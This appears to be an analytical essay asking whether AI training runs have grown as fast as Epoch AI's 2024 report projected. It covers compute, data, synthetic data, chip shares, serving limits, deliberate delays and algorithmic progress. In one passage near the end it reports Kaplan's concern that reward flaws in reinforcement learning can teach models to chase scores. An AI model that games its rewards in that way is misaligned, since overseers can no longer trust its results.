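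The clearest statement from a developer concerns GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI discussion of the project, quotes a team member as saying that computation had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that for "some aspects of the data" the team was now "much more data bound". Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, quotes the team as saying it was "no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce".

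These remarks suggest that better data would have improved the model more than extra chips, but they don't give a lack of data as the reason OpenAI made the run smaller. Google DeepMind seems to have faced a similar change. The show notes for the MAD Podcast's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), an interview with Sebastian Borgeaud, who helped lead pretraining for Gemini 3, describe a shift from "infinite data" to a "data-limited regime". But Borgeaud also argued that scaling still worked.

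### Data that models write

Epoch expected synthetic data to help, but left it out of the 2024 estimate because the research was new and the evidence was mixed. The main argument for synthetic data is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a model can write many solutions to a programming problem, and the developer can run tests and keep only those that pass.

Epoch also estimated how much computation it would take to generate training data with a model. Suppose a developer uses a model with N parameters to produce data for a new model trained with ten times as much computation. The old model normally needs 2N operations to write a token. If it reasons step by step, it needs about ten times as many, or 20N, but its outputs should be about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the computation. The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters,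 so training it on one token takes 6 × 3.2 × N, or about 19N operations. Producing the data therefore takes about as much computation as training on it, which doubles the total. For a developer whose computation grows fourfold a year, that is a delay of six months. Epoch called the calculation very speculative, since nobody had shown that the method worked in pretraining at the largest scale.

The best-known danger is "model collapse", in which models learn from the unchecked output of earlier models, so errors can accumulate and rare knowledge can disappear. Developers may train on such output by accident as AI-generated text spreads across the web. Fortune (2024) reported that Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation was already worried about a flood of automatically generated "garbage content". Checking the output helps, but it works best in mathematics and programming, where wrong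 answers are easy to detect. Epoch warned that where checks are unreliable, using more computation may stop improving the data.

Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2024 that the company had experimented with "generating lots of synthetic data", though he stressed that quality mattered. In September 2025, Epoch wrote that leading models were "widely believed" to make heavy use of synthetic data, but this is not the developers' own confirmation. Supply is unlikely to be the obstacle, because OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year.

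The evidence is firmer for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. According to Epoch, the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers to train its R1 reasoning model, and R1 generated trillions of tokens while working on them, roughly 100,000 for each human-written token. Human data still matters, but developers need hard problems with checkable answers more than they need more web text.

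It is less clear how much new ability this creates. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do, in which case pretraining data would still limit them. However, some of the training lasted only a few hundred steps, so the result is weak evidence about what much longer training can do. Epoch also points out that synthetic data can draw on more than a model's existing knowledge. Tests and simulated environments provide new information, and developers can get more of it by spending more on computation.

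## Have training runs grown as fast as the report said they could?

The largest known training run was ahead of the 4x-a-year path in 2025. Runs may have fallen behind it since, and most of Anthropic's have. Developers rarely disclose how much computation they use, so it is hard to say more about the industry as a whole. In May 2026 Epoch AI had only limited data on closed models released after early 2025.

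### Known runs and the path

If training runs grew fourfold a year from 5e25 FLOP in 2024, they would reach about 2e26 FLOP in 2025, 8e26 in 2026, 3e27 in 2027, 1.3e28 in 2028 and 2e29 in 2030. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP to train, two and a half times the 2025 figure. From there, growth of 3.3-fold a year would have been enough to reach 2e29 in 2030.

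Anthropic's recent runs are much smaller. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far less, and outsiders tend to overestimate the compute used, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote at about the same time, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that the total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). A run of 1e26 FLOP is half of the path's figure for 2025 and an eighth of its figure for 2026.

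But "most" allows for exceptions. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and model sizes, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 1e26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov's numbers are guesses. In one of the reply's calculations, Nesov assumed 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. Before the disclosure, in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (2026), Nesov had guessed 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Mythos 5.

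The growth that developers still need depends on which figure is right for the largest run of 2026:

| Largest run of 2026 (FLOP) | Basis | Yearly growth needed to reach 2e29 in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | Kaplan's upper limit for most Claude models | 6.7-fold |
| 3e26 | Nesov's supposition for Fable 5.0 | 5.1-fold |
| 5e26 | Grok 4, if no run has passed it | 4.5-fold |
| 8e26 | The 4x-a-year path | 4-fold |
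| 1.3e27 | Nesov's earlier guess for 2026 | 3.5-fold |

If Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is right, the first two rows describe Anthropic's position but not the industry's. The industry's largest runs would need to grow at most 4.5-fold a year, which is faster than the trend but not implausibly fast. Anthropic's runs would have to grow 2,000-fold in four years to get from 1e26 to 2e29 FLOP.

Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will take about 1.5e27 FLOP, half of what the path requires for 2027. The earlier guess of 6e27 was based on 8-bit arithmetic, and the new one is based on 16-bit. Chips before Nvidia's newest generation do twice as many operations per second in 8-bit, so the number format, rather than a smaller commitment of chips, may account for about a factor of two in the fourfold drop. If Nesov is right, Anthropic has not yet made the switch to 8-bit training that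 the 2024 report expected by 2030.

### Are there enough chips for larger runs?

Epoch AI used recent purchases to estimate one developer's share of the world's AI chips at 10% to 40%. Meta, for instance, reportedly bought a quarter of the H100s shipped to major companies in 2023. Epoch AI expected the developer to use 80% of its chips for training, based on a rule of thumb. If a company uses about as much computation to serve a model as it used to train it, and the next model takes four times as much to train, training takes up four-fifths of the company's computation.

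The leading developers owned or rented a smaller share of the world's AI chips than Epoch assumed. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably a little over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but Google DeepMind probably had access to slightly less than half of that. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were therefore near the bottom of the report's range, and Anthropic and xAI appear to have been below it.

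This could change well before 2030. Epoch gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power grows a third faster than the world total. Their combined share would double to 40% in two and a half years, giving each about the 20% that the 2024 report assumed.

Even their present shares are more than enough for the path. If OpenAI had put 80% of its chips at the end of 2025 into one three-month run, in 16-bit at 40% of their rated speed, the run would have reached about 4e27 FLOP, five times the path's figure for 2026. A company's chips are not all in one place, but Amazon's Indiana campus alone had about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at that time, enough for 1.6e27 FLOP in three months at the same 40% of rated speed. A run of 1e26 FLOP would need only about 32,000 H100s, or about 3% of Anthropic's total.

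So a shortage of chips can't explain why most Claude models are so small, and neither can a shortage of money. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You, who was also an author of the 2024 report, found that Anthropic's spending on computation has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Company budgets have kept to the trend or beaten it, but a smaller share of them seems to go to any single run.

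### Where the computation goes instead

Serving customers takes some of the computation, but research probably takes more. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, even if no single run is very large. Few measurements of the split exist. Larsen and Dean, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), illustrate their proposal for public disclosure with a made-up company that uses 64% of its computation for research on capabilities and 19% for customers. If those proportions are roughly right for Anthropic, experiments and discarded attempts use many times as much computation as the final run of a typical model.

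Spending that way makes sense when methods improve quickly, because a company that commits its chips to a nine-month run ends with a model built on nine-month-old methods. The 2024 report used the same reasoning to argue that runs would probably stay under six months unless progress in hardware or software slowed, but didn't apply that reasoning to the share of its chips a company would commit to a run.

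Reinforcement learning gave developers another reason not to enlarge pretraining. The data that Kaplan published include pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and an index that combines many tests of ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A developer who saw those results in early 2025 had little reason to pay for another GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, as Transformer noted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

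Big models were also hard to serve quickly. The chips read the model's parameters from memory to write each token, so a company wants the whole model to fit in a few tightly connected groups of chips. Nesov calculates that a model trained with 2e26 FLOP in 2024 would ideally have had 4.2 trillion parameters, but two H100 servers could run a model with only about 1.3 trillion at an acceptable speed. Nesov guesses that GPT-4.5 took about 6e26 FLOP, three times the path's figure for 2025. It would have needed five of the servers available at its release, limiting it to about 44 tokens a second.

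OpenAI's later flagships may have been smaller for this reason. Nesov thinks GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 probably all came from one pretraining run of late 2023 or early 2024, at roughly 2e26 FLOP. Nesov also predicted, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, that OpenAI would keep the smaller GPT-5 as its main model until mid to late 2026, when it would have enough of Nvidia's larger racks.

The need to serve finished models probably held back the largest models of 2024 more than any of the four constraints in the 2024 report, which omits it. It should matter less from now on. Nesov estimates that the new racks can hold the optimally sized models of 2026, and that from 2028 the limit will again be the computation available for pretraining.

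Nesov's earlier projection also shows how much the training share matters. Nesov assumed that the largest pretraining run would use about a quarter to a third of a company's power, instead of 80% of its chips, and projected a largest run of 1e29 FLOP in 2030 and 2.2e29 in 2031. Developers would then reach the report's figure a year late. Nesov has since lowered the estimates for the next few models, so that date now looks optimistic.

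### Holding back on purpose

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If training runs grow fourfold a year, they grow by about 17% in six weeks. That is far less than the uncertainty in any of the estimates above, so a single delay of this length would hardly affect the size of training runs in 2030.

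Repeated delays or formal limits could slow the growth of training runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each developer adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross them only once it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Larsen and Dean want companies to move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. The principles for legislation in Amodei's announcement include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

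Kaplan wants any limit to cover more than pretraining loss. If developers could not improve pretraining, they might use smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous because flaws in the rewards can teach a model to chase scores. A limit on pretraining alone would shrink the pretraining runs described in the 2024 report without necessarily slowing AI progress as much.

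### Does slower growth count against the report?

A critic can reasonably argue that it does. The report reached 2e29 FLOP by extending a trend that it attributed to developers' confidence in scaling. It also assumed that companies would use 80% of their chips for training, which depends on their behavior as well as on supply. If the largest run of 2030 gets 3% of a company's chips, the share a 1e26 FLOP run would have had at Anthropic in late 2025, the report's central estimate for chips falls from 9e29 FLOP to about 3e28.

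In the report's defense, Epoch was estimating how large a run a determined company could manage, and a company that chooses not to use all its chips for one run still has that capacity. So far the evidence on that question favors Epoch. By the end of 2025 OpenAI could have done a training run well above the report's path for 2026. The chips that a developer buys for customers and experiments can also be used for a giant run, so the developer would lose a few months of revenue and research but wouldn't need to buy a new $200 billion cluster.

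The defense works for the 2024 estimate but not for Epoch's 2025 forecast that scaling was likely to continue through 2030. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence against that forecast if "scaling" refers to the size of individual runs, but only weak evidence if it refers to total AI computation, which has kept growing quickly.

Slow growth could eventually make a 2e29 FLOP run less feasible too. Developers learn to run large clusters through experience, and a company whose biggest run was 5e26 FLOP would have to manage a 400-fold increase, probably across several sites. It would also have less evidence to show investors of what another large increase in pretraining would achieve.

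### Does a leap like GPT-2 to GPT-4 still need 2e29 FLOP?

Kaplan would probably say that training runs have not grown as fast as the report said they could. Kaplan argues that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 1e26 FLOP as AI research becomes more productive. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar guess, that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. This matters for regulation because laws in California and New York use 1e26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 1e25 since June 2026.

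Estimates of the speed of this progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training computation needed for a given level of ability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Ho and colleagues found a rate of about threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's own estimate, which includes later training stages, is 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. But it measures how fast the computation needed to match an existing ability falls, and progress at the frontier may be slower.

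GPT-4 was trained with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and it also benefited from four years of improvements in methods. If those improvements made training three times as efficient each year, they are worth a factor of 81, so a developer using 2019 methods would have needed about 800,000 times GPT-2's computation to match GPT-4. Another leap of that size would take the equivalent of 800,000 times GPT-4's computation, using the methods GPT-4 was trained with. A model trained with 1e26 FLOP gets a factor of five from computation alone.

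If methods improve threefold a year from 2023 and training runs stay at 1e26 FLOP, better methods won't make up the rest of the leap that Epoch described until about 2034. At tenfold a year they will do so in 2028, and at the top of MIRI's range they would have done so already. A developer that keeps to the 4x-a-year path completes the leap by 2029 even at the slowest of these rates, with a run of about 5e28 FLOP. The leap therefore probably never required the full 2e29 FLOP, and the size of run it does require depends mostly on how fast methods improve, which researchers can't estimate to within a factor of ten.

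"Effective" computation of this kind is also an imperfect guide to what models can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, but the capability index had not sped up to match. The index has kept rising, though. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's own version of the index in November 2026, scoring higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

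Large runs are still useful when methods improve, because a developer can apply better methods at any scale. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 make pretraining about three times as efficient. If Fable 5.0 took 3e26 FLOP, a developer could now match it with 1e26, but would need more to match Fable 5.2. Anthropic can use the saving to make the same model more cheaply or a better one for the same price. A competitor willing to use 2e29 FLOP would get the same efficiency gain on a run 2,000 times as large as the 1e26 FLOP one.
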